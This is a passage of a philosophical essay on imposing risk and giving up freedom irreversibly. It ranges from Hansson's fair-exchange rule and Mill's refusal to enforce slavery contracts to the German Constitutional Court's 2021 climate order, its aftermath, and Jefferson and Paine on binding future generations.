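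Thresholds also fail when many people each impose a small risk. Suppose a city has a million drivers, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a certain pedestrian in a given year. Each driver's risk is below any plausible threshold, but together they give her a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. If we apply the threshold only to individual drivers, we cannot distinguish a city with reasonable traffic laws from one with none.

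Hansson instead starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, and asks when other considerations override it. Total benefits that exceed total risks are not enough. A polluting factory may enrich Sweden as a whole while its neighbours bear nearly all the danger to health. But requiring each risk to benefit the person exposed to it would be too strict, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a particular stranger's drive across Stockholm. She does gain from a system that lets her and others drive on the same terms.

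People can exchange different kinds of risk. A woman may be endangered by a factory whose products she never uses, while she uses the products of another factory that endangers people elsewhere. But a system could benefit everyone and still be unjust. Hansson imagines a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. He therefore proposes that people may expose someone to a risk only if the risk is part of a wider social system of risk-taking that benefits her and treats her fairly.

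This is a better answer than a threshold because it offers a substitute for the compensation that irreparable harm rules out. The driver can't promise to make up for killing a pedestrian, but he can say that she too has had the use of roads, ambulances and deliveries, on fair terms. The first premise of the repair argument was therefore too strong. People may sometimes impose a risk of irreparable harm if those exposed receive a fair share of the benefits of the system that creates the risk. Hansson calls his rule preliminary, and it leaves open what share is fair. It also requires looking at each group of people separately, since the benefits of traffic may outweigh the risks for most residents but not for a child who lives beside a motorway and whose family has no car.

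A fair exchange of risks does not permit carelessness. Hayenhjelm notes that the justification for a risk depends on whether people could pursue the same good more safely, or give it up without increasing some other risk. A company that exposes people to unnecessary risk to save money on safety measures wrongs all of them, including those who are never harmed. Drivers therefore still owe pedestrians working brakes and a reasonable speed, and this duty is stronger because a pedestrian who is killed can't be compensated.

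Some risks cannot easily be covered by an exchange of this kind. A fatal crash leaves the road system in place, and the survivors continue to benefit from it. But if an accident destroyed the society that shares out the benefits, nobody would be left to keep the bargain. The villagers below the valley get nothing from the development, so the owner can't appeal to an exchange unless he gives them a fair share of the gains. He could also ask for their consent, which is impractical for a city full of drivers but possible for one landowner and one village.

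## Giving up one's own freedom for good

Consent of the kind the valley's owner could seek from the villagers makes many risks acceptable, but it raises a problem of its own when a person agrees to give up freedom permanently, because she can't withdraw the agreement if she comes to regret it. Whether other people should stop her, or refuse to hold her to it, depends on how care about permanent loss relates to freedom. People make three claims about this and often run them together:

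- A duty not to harm others takes away no freedom worth the name.
- The duty takes away some freedom now and saves more for later.
- The duty protects the capacity to choose, on which all freedom rests.

These claims need different support. Suppose a law bans a landowner from felling an ancient wood. If the ban takes no real freedom from him, its defenders don't have to show that it saves any. If they say it saves freedom for later, they have to compare his loss with what he and others will gain. If they say it protects the capacity to choose, they have to show that a person's ability to run her own life depends on the wood. That may be true of a villager who lives off the wood, but it is hardly true of a tourist who admires it.

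The claim about saving freedom involves comparing options at different times. A law that prevents an 18-year-old from signing away 30 years of labour takes one option from her now and leaves her with many at 25. Other comparisons are harder because options have no common unit, and harder still when one generation gives up options and another gains them.

### Whether a justified restriction costs freedom

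John Locke thought that a law which only keeps people away from bogs and precipices hardly deserves to be called a confinement. Some later philosophers built this thought into the definition of freedom, so that one person restricts another's freedom only by doing something he has no right to do. Such a definition is called "moralised" because applying it requires first deciding what is right. G. A. Cohen found one in Nozick's defence of private property and objected that it absurdly implies that a murderer justly sent to prison is as free there as he was before. The murderer isn't free, because he can't leave, even though the court has a good reason to take his freedom away.

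Cohen's objection matters for precaution because a definition on which a justified restriction takes away no freedom hides what the restricted person loses. Suppose the government could protect the village either by banning all felling or by banning it only on the steepest slopes. Most people would say that it should choose the narrower ban. A defender of the moralised definition can agree, and say that the total ban is unjustified because it is wider than necessary. But the reason to avoid an unnecessarily wide ban is that a narrower one leaves the landowner free, in the ordinary sense, to do more.

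A weaker version of the claim is that the freedom to harm others has no value. This is plausible for murder but less so for precaution, because the feared harm may not be real. If a regulator stops a company from releasing the oil-eating bacterium, and the bacterium turns out to be benign, the company has lost a freedom that was worth something to it and to others.

*On Liberty* (1859), by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, contains remarks on both sides. Mill says of limits on trade that "all restraint, *quâ* restraint, is an evil". Yet he says that laws forbidding couples to marry unless they can support a family are "not objectionable as violations of liberty", because having children one can't support injures others. These remarks are consistent if a "violation" is a wrongful restraint. A law can then restrain people without violating their liberty, even though the restraint is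 still bad in itself.

Mill comes closer to the moralised view in his example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, anyone may seize him "without any real infringement of his liberty", since he does not want to fall into the river. But Mill limits this to cases where the bridge is certain to fail. If it only might fail, people should warn the man and let him decide, because nobody else can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk.

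Mill lets the state act before any harm occurs when the danger is to other people, but he thinks governments are more likely to abuse the power to prevent crime than the power to punish it. Officials can describe almost any legitimate freedom as making some offence easier. If such restrictions took away no freedom, there would be nothing to weigh against the officials' argument.

### Mill's refusal to enforce slavery contracts

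The claim that care protects the capacity to choose does not depend on a moralised definition. The hardest case for it is a person who wants to give that capacity away. Mill generally opposed interfering with people for their own good, but he noted with approval that in England and most comparable countries a contract to sell oneself into slavery would be void.

Mill argues that society leaves a person's voluntary acts alone out of consideration for his liberty. His choice is evidence that he finds what he has chosen desirable, or at least bearable, and he usually does best if he can pursue his good in his own way. But a man who sells himself into slavery gives up all later use of his liberty, which was the reason for letting him decide. Because he is no longer free to leave, the fact that he stays is not evidence that he finds his position desirable or bearable. Mill concludes that the principle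 of freedom cannot require that anyone "should be free not to be free".

One of the two arguments in this passage is that a slave cannot update his consent. Suppose a man sells himself at 25 to raise money for his parents. His signature is good evidence of what he wants at 25. By 40 his parents have died, his master has turned cruel and he would like a family of his own, but his staying doesn't show that he still consents, because he can't leave. An ordinary employee gives some new evidence of her consent each morning she goes to work.

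This argument is stronger against a contract for life than against one for a year, and it would lose much of its force if the slave could recover his freedom at set intervals. It also fits Mill's next claim, that almost every contract should allow some liberty to withdraw, except those about money or what money can buy. He respectfully quotes Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that contracts for personal services should bind only for a limited time, and that either partner should be able to end a marriage by declaring the wish to do so. Mill adds that someone who has encouraged another person to build a life around a promise, or has had children in a marriage, has moral obligations that remain even if the law allows them to leave.

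The other argument is that liberty defeats its own purpose when someone uses it to end his liberty. If society protects choices because freedom is valuable, a choice that destroys freedom has no claim to that protection. This argument has more trouble with other cases, though it sounds stronger. A patient who refuses life-saving treatment also gives up every later choice, so the argument would allow doctors to treat him by force. Like Cohen's opponents, Mill makes it true by definition that refusing to enforce a man's sale of himself takes no freedom away, when he says that it is "not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom". But a man who wants to sell himself has one option fewer if no court will enforce the sale, even though the courts may be right to refuse.

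The argument about updating consent is therefore the better of the two, but it can't be the whole case against slavery contracts. In his letters, Mill also objected to "coolie" labour contracts, which he regarded as a form of slavery even when workers entered them voluntarily. Those contracts usually ended after a few years, so permanence can't have been his only objection. A more complete account would add that a slave loses freedom as non-domination, which is a serious loss even if it lasts only five years.

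It also matters that Mill's argument requires so little of the law. The courts need only refuse to force a man to keep serving a master after he has changed his mind. The law does not have to punish him for serving, and he may serve until he dies if he keeps choosing to.

### Irrevocable choices that the law allows

Liberal societies let adults make many choices that they cannot take back. A man may have a vasectomy, which surgeons can only sometimes reverse. A patient may refuse a blood transfusion even if they die as a result, and almost any adult may have a child.

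The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* (2012) describes a moral right against interference with decisions about having children, which philosophers base on people's control over their own bodies and over important decisions in their lives. Governments in many countries have violated this right through forced sterilisation, and critics argue that rules requiring poor women to accept contraceptive implants in return for medical aid continue those policies. Control over one's own body is a reason to permit voluntary sterilisation as well as to forbid forced sterilisation.

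Parenthood fits Mill's argument about consent especially badly. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued that people cannot know beforehand what having a child will be like for them, and that it may change what they care about. If so, their wish to have a child is weak evidence that being a parent will suit them. They can give the child up for adoption, which may end their legal duties, but they can't go back to never having had a child. Mill did favour restrictions on parenthood, but to protect the child and other workers, not to protect parents from their own regret.

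All these choices are at least partly permanent, so permanence does not explain why the law treats slavery differently. How much freedom a person gives up explains part of the difference. After a sterilisation, a woman still decides where to live, whom to love and what work to do, while a slave decides none of these. But this does not explain why a patient may refuse a life-saving transfusion, since death leaves him with no choices.

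The remaining difference is that other people have to keep a slave enslaved. Someone has to catch him if he runs away, whereas the sterilised woman has no master and stays sterile without anybody's help. The state can therefore prevent permanent slavery by doing nothing when the master asks for its help. But it would have to stop the surgeon to prevent a permanent operation, and it might have to hold the patient down to prevent a death from refused treatment. A government that forbade all irrevocable choices would therefore put patients under another person's control, even though it would free slaves from such control.

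Not everyone accepts that such choices are a person's own affair. In *Beyond Price*, Velleman rejects what he calls "egoistic voluntarism", now the prevailing view on ending one's own life and creating new ones. Both sides can agree that death is permanent, but they disagree about what life is worth and whom it concerns.

### Waiting periods

A state can make people wait instead of forbidding a choice they might regret. In the United States, Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, generally pays for a sterilisation only if at least 30 days have passed since the patient signed the consent form. The federal government introduced the rule in the 1970s, after doctors sterilised many poor women without proper consent.

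With a waiting period, people have to confirm their decision later, while they can still withdraw, so a brief fear or a doctor's pressure is less likely to determine it. They still can't revise their consent after the operation. Suppose that 100 people ask for a sterilisation, and 90 would be glad of it for life while 10 would regret it. A ban would prevent 10 regrets but deny 90 people something they rightly want. If 6 of the 10 would change their minds within a month, a month's wait would prevent those 6 regrets and delay the operation for the 90. Officials don't need to predict who will regret it, because patients who change their minds during the wait can withdraw.

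The conditions for waiting in the valley apply here too. If people regret sterilisation only after ten years, when they meet a new partner, they will learn very little by waiting a month. Waiting can also take the choice away. A woman who planned to have the operation just after giving birth may miss her chance if she signed the form too late, and then become pregnant again. The Medicaid rule has shorter waiting periods for premature births and emergencies, but it still places a burden on poor women that women with private insurance may not face. A patient who will die within days may not survive even a short wait.

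Mill rejected a general requirement for a doctor's certificate to buy poison, since it would always cost money and would sometimes keep the poison from people who needed it for legitimate purposes. He preferred warning labels and a register of each buyer's name, address and stated purpose. These precautions would hardly hinder honest buyers but would make it much harder for a murderer to escape detection. A waiting period before a permanent choice is likewise a small burden on people who are sure of what they want, provided it is short and the option is still available when it ends.

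### A child's right to an open future

Children often have to live with the permanent results of choices that others made for them, whereas adults who regret an irrevocable choice at least made it themselves. In 1980 the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future". They share some rights with adults, such as the right not to be assaulted, but other rights, such as the right to practise a religion of one's choice, need an ability to choose that young children don't have. Feinberg thought that these rights are held in trust for children until they can use them. Someone who cut off a two-month-old baby's legs would violate in advance its right to walk down the street, even though it can't walk yet.

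*Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) explains the image of a trustee, who protects these rights partly against the child herself. Adults are treated less strictly and may take up a sport that could disable them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* gives three reasons for the difference: children can't yet make considered choices, what happens in childhood affects the rest of a person's life in largely irreversible ways, and a life in which people can choose is worth more than one in which they can't.

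The philosopher Joseph Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child’s Right to an Open Future* (2014), reconstructs an argument that Feinberg seems to have had in mind. In a slightly shortened form, it runs:

1. Adults' rights protect certain choices, so nobody else may make those choices for them without a very strong reason.
2. Children who grow up to be autonomous will have these rights.
3. Therefore, without such a reason, nobody may make the protected choices for them when they are adults.
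4. Therefore, without such a reason, nobody may make those choices for them now.

Millum rejects the last step, arguing that respecting somebody's autonomy means respecting what she decides now. If Amitabh lends Bailu his pen today, it doesn't matter that he refused yesterday or would refuse tomorrow. On this view, a young child has no autonomy to respect yet. Millum thinks examples such as the baby's legs are misleading because the attacker also violates the child's present right to an intact body and destroys a basic capacity, not just some options.

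Limiting the argument to permanent decisions may repair part of it. Suppose a father sends his daughter to a religious school, and she can leave the faith at 20. He has chosen for her as a child but left her free to choose as an adult. Now suppose he could sign a permanently binding contract committing her to marry a certain man at 20. This would not affect her body today, but it would make a choice for her as an adult, which step 3 already forbids. So the inference looks sound for decisions that will still bind the child when she is an adult and that she will then be unable to change.

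This doesn't mean that parents must keep every option open. Claudia Mills objected in 2003 that no upbringing can do so, and that some options aren't worth having. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that it credits to Richard Arneson and Ian Shapiro, in which intensive musical training may shut a gifted child out of other careers, but without it he would probably lose the career in music. Similarly, a girl whose parents take her to a different church every month can't also grow up inside a single faith.

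Feinberg sometimes wrote that education should leave a child with as many opportunities as possible. Millum illustrates how much that would demand with the example of Shamina, who takes a good job in another city, where her son's new school is adequate but offers no music and one fewer foreign language. If the boy has a right to the largest possible set of options, she has violated it by moving, which is hard to believe. A more moderate right to a reasonable range of options avoids this result. But Millum points out that the idea of an open future can't tell us which options matter or why. He concludes in *No right to an open future* that the sound claims made in the name of an open future rest on the child's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights.

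It is also unclear when an option is open. American discussions often focus on the Amish, a Christian community whose members live apart from much of modern life. In 1972 the Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Ebels-Duggan, in *Featured Philosop-her*, notes that Amish parents also want their children to live by values the children themselves endorse. Those who say that the children's future is closed must therefore mean that the children lack access to other ways of life. Yet no law prevents a grown Amish man from becoming an engineer. He would have to make up years of schooling and might lose contact with his family, so the path is more difficult than closed. Defining irreversible harm raised the same question of degree.

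The part of Feinberg's argument that survives gives parents a reason to leave a permanent decision to the child once she is an adult, if it can wait that long. A cosmetic operation on a healthy child can usually wait until she is 18. But parents have to decide about early violin training and a first language while she is young, and any choice they make will close off some options.

### Binding oneself to gain something

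Sometimes people deliberately give up options because they will be better off without them. Homer's Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. The social theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) as a model of how someone who expects to act irrationally can protect himself by removing the options he would misuse.

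The ropes would be useless if Ulysses could withdraw his consent while he hears the song. This is consistent with Mill's argument, because what Ulysses says under the song's influence is poor evidence of what is good for him. Mill similarly allowed people to restrain someone who is delirious or too excited to think. The ropes also come off once the ship has passed, whereas a slavery contract binds a man permanently, even when he is thinking clearly.

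Some psychiatric patients make the same kind of arrangement, asking doctors to treat them during a future episode of mania even if they refuse at the time. Such an arrangement needs some test of incapacity besides the patient's change of mind. Without one, a master could dismiss his slave's wish to leave by saying that the slave is only upset.

People also bind themselves to influence what others do. Suppose a woman wants to borrow $10,000 to open a bakery. No bank will lend her the money if she can decide not to repay it. Her commitment to repay gives her the option of opening a bakery only because she can't withdraw it. Thomas Schelling described a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. Both would gain if the victim could make an unbreakable promise of silence. Because the victim would be free to break any promise he made, the kidnapper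 may kill him.

Gerald Dworkin, another American philosopher, argued in a 1982 essay that more choice isn't always better than less. Choosing takes time and effort. Having a choice also makes people responsible for results that nobody could have blamed on them before, and others may press them to choose a certain way. Velleman applies this to assisted dying. A patient who has the option of a quick death can no longer stay alive by default, and may feel she has to justify her choice to the relatives who look after her. The option could make her worse off even if she never takes it.

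These points count both for and against enforcing slavery contracts. A father might be able to pay for his child's operation only by selling himself, and no buyer would pay much for a slave who could leave the next day. When courts refuse to enforce the sale, they take away his only way to raise the money. But if courts did enforce such sales, lenders could start asking poor borrowers to pledge themselves, and people who can now borrow without doing so might no longer be able to. The refusal protects those people but harms the father. Mill's exception for contracts about money is sensible here, because a debt gives the lender a claim on the baker's earnings but leaves her free to close the bakery and move away.

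### What permanence justifies within one life

When a choice is permanent, there is good reason to make sure that the person understands it, that nobody is forcing her and that she still wants it after a suitable wait. Parents also have a reason to leave some permanent decisions to the adult their child will become. If a choice would stay permanent only through continuing force, courts have a reason to refuse to use that force, though the reason is much stronger when another person would hold unchecked power over her.

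Permanence alone doesn't justify forbidding a competent adult to make a choice that mainly concerns herself. The duty to avoid mistakes that can't be corrected applies to mistakes that affect others. A woman who chooses sterilisation at 30 and regrets it at 40 can no longer correct her mistake, which is sad, but she has wronged nobody else.

One might answer that the woman of 40 is, in the way that matters, a different person from the woman of 30. Derek Parfit argued that the ties between a person's earlier and later selves can weaken with time, and that great imprudence may therefore be morally wrong, much as harming another person is. If so, the state would have some reason to protect the woman of 40 from the woman of 30. But the woman of 40 may instead be glad of a decision that gave her ten years without fear of pregnancy, and a ban would harm her. Nobody knows for certain when she is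 30 whether she will regret the decision or be glad of it, but she can usually judge this better than an official can.

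## Freedom divided between present and future people

A woman who chooses sterilisation at 30 decides for the woman she will be at 40. When a society uses up something it cannot replace, the people who go without may not be the people who benefit, and some of those who go without may not yet be born. It is then harder to defend a restriction by saying that it reduces freedom now to save more for later, because a gain to one person doesn't automatically justify a loss to another.

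Germany's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court, faced this problem when several groups challenged the Federal Climate Change Act of December 2019. The Act required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55% from their 1990 level by 2030, and set yearly emission limits for the sectors of the economy until then. It named climate neutrality by 2050 as a long-term goal, but left the government to set the limits for the years after 2030 by ordinance in 2025. The complainants, who included German teenagers, people living on or near the German coast, and 15 people from Bangladesh and Nepal, argued that the Act allowed too many emissions. In the court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), eight judges held unanimously that part of the Act violated the fundamental rights of the complainants living in Germany.

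### How emissions now limit freedom later

The judges began with the physics of climate change. People cannot at present remove carbon dioxide (CO2) from the air on a large scale, and the world warms roughly in proportion to all the CO2 that people have emitted. Stopping warming at a given temperature therefore means keeping future emissions within a fixed amount, which climate scientists call a carbon budget, and each tonne emitted today leaves one tonne less for later.

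The next premise is Article 20a of the Basic Law, the German constitution, which requires the state to protect the natural conditions that life depends on, partly for the sake of people not yet born. The judges read this as a duty to limit warming and eventually to reach climate neutrality, the point at which emissions no longer add to the greenhouse gases in the air. They took the limit from the Act, in which parliament had adopted the 2015 Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming since pre-industrial times well below 2°C, and preferably to 1.5°C.

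Together, these premises imply that a law allowing high emissions now threatens freedom later. Almost everything people do, from commuting to heating a flat, causes some emissions. As the budget shrinks, the duty to protect the climate weighs more heavily against the freedom to do these things, and the state will have to restrict them more severely. Parliament's decision about how much people may emit in 2025 therefore partly determines what they may lawfully do in 2035. The court called this an "advance interference-like effect" on freedom.

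Buser (2022) recounts in *Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties, and Intergenerational Equity* that a Berlin court had dismissed an earlier climate case because the state could still protect the climate later. The Constitutional Court could accept that and still find a violation, because protecting the climate later would restrict people's freedom more. The complainants could not wait until 2031 to object, because by then nobody could restore the part of the carbon budget that Germany had used. The state therefore had to justify the future restrictions in 2021.

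To do so, it had to show that they were proportionate. German courts ordinarily use this test to ask whether a restriction burdens somebody too heavily for the good it does. Here the judges applied it across generations, ruling that people living now may not use up most of the budget while making few cuts themselves if that would leave later generations to make drastic ones.

### Nineteen years or two

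The figures came from the German Advisory Council on the Environment, an expert body that advises the government. The council started from the global estimates of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and chose a warming limit of 1.75°C, with a 67% chance of staying within it. It then gave Germany a share equal to its 1.1% of the world's population, which left 6.7 gigatonnes of CO2 from 2020 onwards. The Act allowed about 7 gigatonnes of all greenhouse gases by 2030, of which more than 6 would be CO2. Less than 1 gigatonne would remain, barely enough for another year at the emission levels expected for 2031.

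As a rough calculation, suppose Germany starts at 0.7 gigatonnes of CO2 a year, about what it emitted in 2019, and cuts emissions by the same amount every year until they reach zero. The 6.7 gigatonnes would then last 19 years. If Germany instead follows the Act until 2030, it will have about half a gigatonne left while still emitting about half a gigatonne a year. Equal yearly cuts would then have to bring emissions to zero in two years.

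Both paths allow the same 6.7 gigatonnes, so restraint today only moves emissions from earlier years to later ones. It therefore protects more freedom than it takes away only if people lose less when they give up a tonne slowly than when they give it up in a hurry. The judges offered a good reason to think so. If a country already has carbon-free transport, a ban on petrol cars restricts its people little, but without that transport the same ban keeps many of them at home. Carbon-free transport takes a long time to build, and people who have used up the budget no longer have that time.

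For the same reason, a fair division need not allow the same emissions every year. Spreading 6.7 gigatonnes evenly over the years from 2020 to 2050 would have allowed about 0.22 gigatonnes a year, less than a third of what Germany was emitting. That would have imposed on people in 2020 the sudden stop that the judges wanted to spare people in 2031. Allowing more emissions in the earlier years is therefore justified, but the judges gave no formula for how much more.

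One could object that technology gets cheaper whether or not a government restricts anything, so people in 2040 may be able to give up a tonne of emissions more easily than people can today. The judges replied that firms and households develop and adopt alternatives only when they expect to need them. If people know early how little the transport sector may emit after a certain date, a carmaker has a reason to change its designs, and a family may choose a home closer to work. This economic claim is plausible, but the judges supported it mainly with general reasoning. They admitted that Germany is a small part of many markets, and that fixing a path too early could mean missing better solutions. Their argument supports announcing limits early more strongly than it supports any particular limit.

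### The order and its limits

In line with this argument, the court left the 55% target in force and gave parliament until the end of 2022 to regulate reductions after 2030. Parliament had to settle the essential points itself rather than leave them to the government, because public parliamentary debate lets citizens and the opposition contest such choices.

The judges also said that when the science is uncertain, Article 20a imposes a "special duty of care" on lawmakers, which requires them to consider even mere indications of possible serious or irreversible harm, as long as those indications are sufficiently reliable. The court supported this with a clause in the United Nations climate convention that closely resembles Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration.

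But the duty had little effect on the outcome. The IPCC had estimated that the world could emit another 420 gigatonnes from 2018 for a 67% chance of staying within 1.5°C, or 1,170 for the same chance of staying within 2°C. Uncertainty about how the climate responds to emissions could change these figures by 400 gigatonnes in either direction, and uncertainty about past warming by another 250. The Act would use nearly all of a German budget of 6.7 gigatonnes without exceeding it, but the actual budget might be larger or smaller, so the judges could not establish a breach of Article 20a. The only violation they found was the lack of a plan for the years after 2030.

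Buser objects that this reverses the logic of precaution, because the danger of passing a climate tipping point should have led the court to examine the Act more strictly. The court's position has some merit, since recognizing that a danger calls for care doesn't settle whether judges or elected politicians should decide how much care is enough. But if uncertainty always widens the politicians' discretion, they can meet a duty to consider warnings without changing what they do. Buser suggests that the court could have narrowed the uncertainty by combining a per-person share with a climate goal safe enough to avoid tipping points.

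The court refused to give climate protection absolute priority. Parliament has to balance it against other interests, although climate protection counts for more as warming gets worse. The court also ruled that two environmental associations could not sue as advocates of nature, because German law gives them no such right.

The complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal lost too. The judges thought it conceivable that Germany owes people abroad some protection from its emissions, but left the question open. They reasoned that any such duty would differ from the duty to people at home, because Germany cannot build dykes or resettle villages in another country. They also concluded that Germany had not violated any such duty. The argument about future freedom could not help these complainants, since German restrictions after 2030 would not apply to them.

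The argument is seriously limited because it protects people only from the laws that a government will have to pass. A German commuter can invoke it against the prospect of losing her car, but a Bangladeshi farmer who may lose his land cannot. Damage from warming falls under a separate duty of protection, which the court reviews much more leniently.

### The Act since 2021

Parliament changed the Act within months and went beyond what the court had required. Greipl and Hugo report in *Fünf Jahre Klima-Urteil des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* that the amendment raised the target for 2030 from 55% to 65%, added a target of 88% for 2040 and moved climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045.

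In 2024 a new governing coalition loosened the Act so that only the country's total emissions count, and individual sectors such as transport and buildings no longer have binding targets. Five environmental associations and more than 54,000 individuals lodged constitutional complaints that September. According to the associations' press release, *Umweltverbände kritisieren Stellungnahme zu Klima-Verfassungsbeschwerden* (Presseportal), the government told the court in 2025 that the amendment was constitutional, while the Advisory Council on the Environment said it made the targets harder to reach. The complainants' lawyers filed a further brief in March 2026.

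In *Klage auf Ergänzung des Klimaschutzprogramms 2023* (2026), the Bundesverwaltungsgericht, Germany's highest administrative court, held that the national climate targets are binding and that environmental associations may sue to have the government's climate programme extended. The ruling partly fills a gap left by the Constitutional Court, which had excluded associations and declined later complaints about a motorway speed limit and the laws of individual states.

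Policy has moved in the other direction. In 2026 parliament dropped a rule against installing new oil and gas heating, although from 2029 owners of such heating must use a growing share of carbon-neutral fuel. That November one of the associations, BUND, announced a complaint against this change and two other laws, on gas power stations and on storing captured CO2. Rhein-Zeitung's *Klimaschützer klagen in Karlsruhe gegen schwarz-rote Politik* includes the government's reply that it is keeping its climate targets. In March the Federal Environment Agency had projected that Germany would narrowly miss its 2030 target without further measures and fall clearly short of its 2040 target.

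Germany therefore has stricter targets than in 2019, but probably lacks the measures to meet them. The dispute over heating raises the original problem on a smaller scale. The complainants fear that boilers installed now could run well into the 2050s. If so, people in 2045 will have to scrap working boilers, pay for scarce clean fuel or accept that Germany misses its goal.

### A loss that the law itself creates

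The future loss of freedom comes partly from the court's legal premise. If parliament relaxed the temperature limit in 2031, or missed it, nobody would have to stop driving. The legal scholar Mathias Hong accepts this point while defending the order in Verfassungsblog's *Intertemporal Freedom in the Historic Climate Protection Ruling* (2023). He calls the effect on freedom "legally mediated" because the constitution itself will require the later restrictions.

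In Max Planck Law's *Climate Protection, the German Federal Constitutional Court* (2023), another German legal scholar, Ulrich Becker, finds it unsatisfactory that an ordinary law supplies the content of a constitutional guarantee. Parliament wrote the Paris goal into the Act, and the judges then used that goal as a constitutional standard to find fault with the same Act. They allowed parliament to change the goal, but only openly, and with a justification if the new goal is weaker.

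The premise also looks less secure as the budget runs out. Rechtsanwälte Günther (2026), the complainants' lawyers, quote an estimate that 130 gigatonnes of CO2 remained in the global budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. At the 2024 rate of emissions, that would last just over three years. If the world uses it up, governments seem more likely to accept more warming than to shut down their economies suddenly, so the threatened emergency stop might never come.

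But dropping the limit would replace one loss of freedom with another. People could go on driving, but they would face more floods, droughts and heatwaves, which restrict what they can do even without any law. More of the loss would also fall on people outside Germany. The objection shows that the court's calculation covers only people who will keep to the limit, but it does not show that generous emissions are harmless to freedom. The judges came close to saying this when they wrote that future generations who wish to go on preserving the foundations of life should not have to practise "radical abstinence" to do so. Persuading people who would rather accept the warming requires a different argument, based on the harm it does to others.

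Buser also complains that the court "keeps turning in circles". The court requires parliament to divide the budget fairly over time but won't say how large the budget is, so it cannot tell whether a particular division is fair. Buser seems right about the amounts, but the court could still criticise the lack of a plan, because people need one whether the budget turns out to be 5 gigatonnes or 9.

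### Pensions and public debt

If one generation may not leave an unfair share of a burden to the next, the same principle might seem to apply to pensions and public debt. The legal scholar Gregor Kirchhof argued in 2021 that justice between generations is a reason not to borrow at the expense of the future. German pensions work similarly, because today's workers pay for today's pensioners and expect a later, smaller generation to pay for their own pensions.

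Becker answers that irreversibility is what links the present to the future in the court's reasoning. People made the pension system and can change it by raising contributions, lowering benefits or letting workers retire later. Reform is slow and unpopular, but a political obstacle isn't comparable to the melting of Greenland's glaciers. He adds that the constitution already requires some balance between the generations within social insurance but doesn't prescribe how to achieve it.

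An earlier case supports him. In 2016 the Constitutional Court refused to hear people who feared that they would one day suffer in badly run nursing homes, because it could not foresee whether they would need a home or which one they would choose. In the climate case, by contrast, the danger grows simply because time passes.

Becker's distinction is sound, but it is less sharp for individuals than for the system. Whether a harm is irreversible depends on the time that matters to those affected. Parliament can repair the pension system in 2050, but it may be unable to give a woman who is then 70 the retirement she paid for all her working life. Public debt also differs from a spent carbon budget because borrowing may leave something useful behind. A government that borrows to build a railway passes on the railway along with the debt, though one that borrows for a tax cut that people spend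 on holidays may pass on only the debt. These are good reasons to take care with pensions and debt, but later parliaments can still share out the losses, whereas they have no comparable way to enlarge a carbon budget.

### Jefferson, Paine and the rights of the living

Laws that protect future people also bind them. Thomas Jefferson raised this difficulty in a letter to James Madison in September 1789. He claimed that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", who may use it and enjoy what it yields as a tenant uses an orchard, and that the dead have no rights over it. Jefferson calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in a little under 19 years. A new majority would then have replaced them, so he concluded that public debts, laws and even constitutions should not outlast 19 years.

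Thomas Paine made a similar argument in *Rights of Man* (1791), his reply to Edmund Burke. Burke had appealed to a declaration, made after the revolution of 1688, in which the English parliament submitted itself and its posterity to the new monarchs for ever. Paine thought that no parliament could have this power, and called "governing beyond the grave" a ridiculous form of tyranny. He wrote that every generation must be as free to act for itself as those before it.

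This view casts doubt on a climate law with targets for 2045, and even more on a constitutional duty that judges enforce, but Jefferson's principle restrains the living as well as the dead. A tenant with a usufruct may pick the fruit but may not cut down the trees. Jefferson's own example of abuse was a generation that borrows from the bankers of Genoa to eat, drink and be merry, and leaves its successors to pay the interest for ever. People who use up nine-tenths of a carbon budget in eleven years are doing something similar, except that their successors could refuse to repay a debt but cannot restore the budget.

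Paine argued that an old law can be legitimate because it stays in force only as long as the living have not repealed it, which he treated as a form of consent. A law that people can repeal therefore leaves them freer than a physical change they cannot undo. Germany's parliament, for example, tightened its climate law in 2021, loosened it in 2024 and dropped the heating rule in 2026, but no parliament can remove the CO2 that Germans emitted in those years by changing the law.

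Jefferson considered and rejected the reply that the living can always repeal a law. He thought that factions capture legislatures and that every new proposal faces obstacles, so a majority that wants to repeal a law may not manage it. The German order creates an obstacle of this kind, because parliament needs a special justification to weaken the climate goal but not to strengthen it. Amending Article 20a would take two-thirds of the votes in both chambers. Restrictions can also have permanent effects. If a glassworks closes because of an emissions rule and its workers move away, a repeal ten years later won't bring it back.

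In his reply of February 1790, Madison doubted that laws should lapse automatically. He feared that property would lose its value as the expiry date approached and that people would struggle over what would replace the laws. He also pointed out that some debts, such as those a nation takes on to repel a conquest, benefit people not yet born, who may fairly inherit part of the cost. The same reasoning could justify borrowing for a clean electricity grid.

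Jefferson's argument still supports one demand, that restrictions stay open to revision in practice. A government can meet it by reviewing its rules at fixed dates and compensating people who would lose their livelihoods for good. The German judges accepted part of this when they said parliament must keep adapting environmental law to the latest science. Lawmakers could also use that duty to justify weaker goals if research showed that warming does less damage than scientists now fear.

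### People whose identity is not settled

Jefferson and Paine assumed there would be later generations with rights of their own. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains a well-known puzzle about this. Who is born depends on who meets whom and when they conceive. A large change in energy policy alters where people work and how they travel, so after a century or so nearly everyone alive would be someone who would not have existed without the change. Suppose Germany keeps burning coal, and a girl is born in 2130 into a hotter country but has a life worth living. She can't say that the coal made her worse off, because without it she would never have been born.

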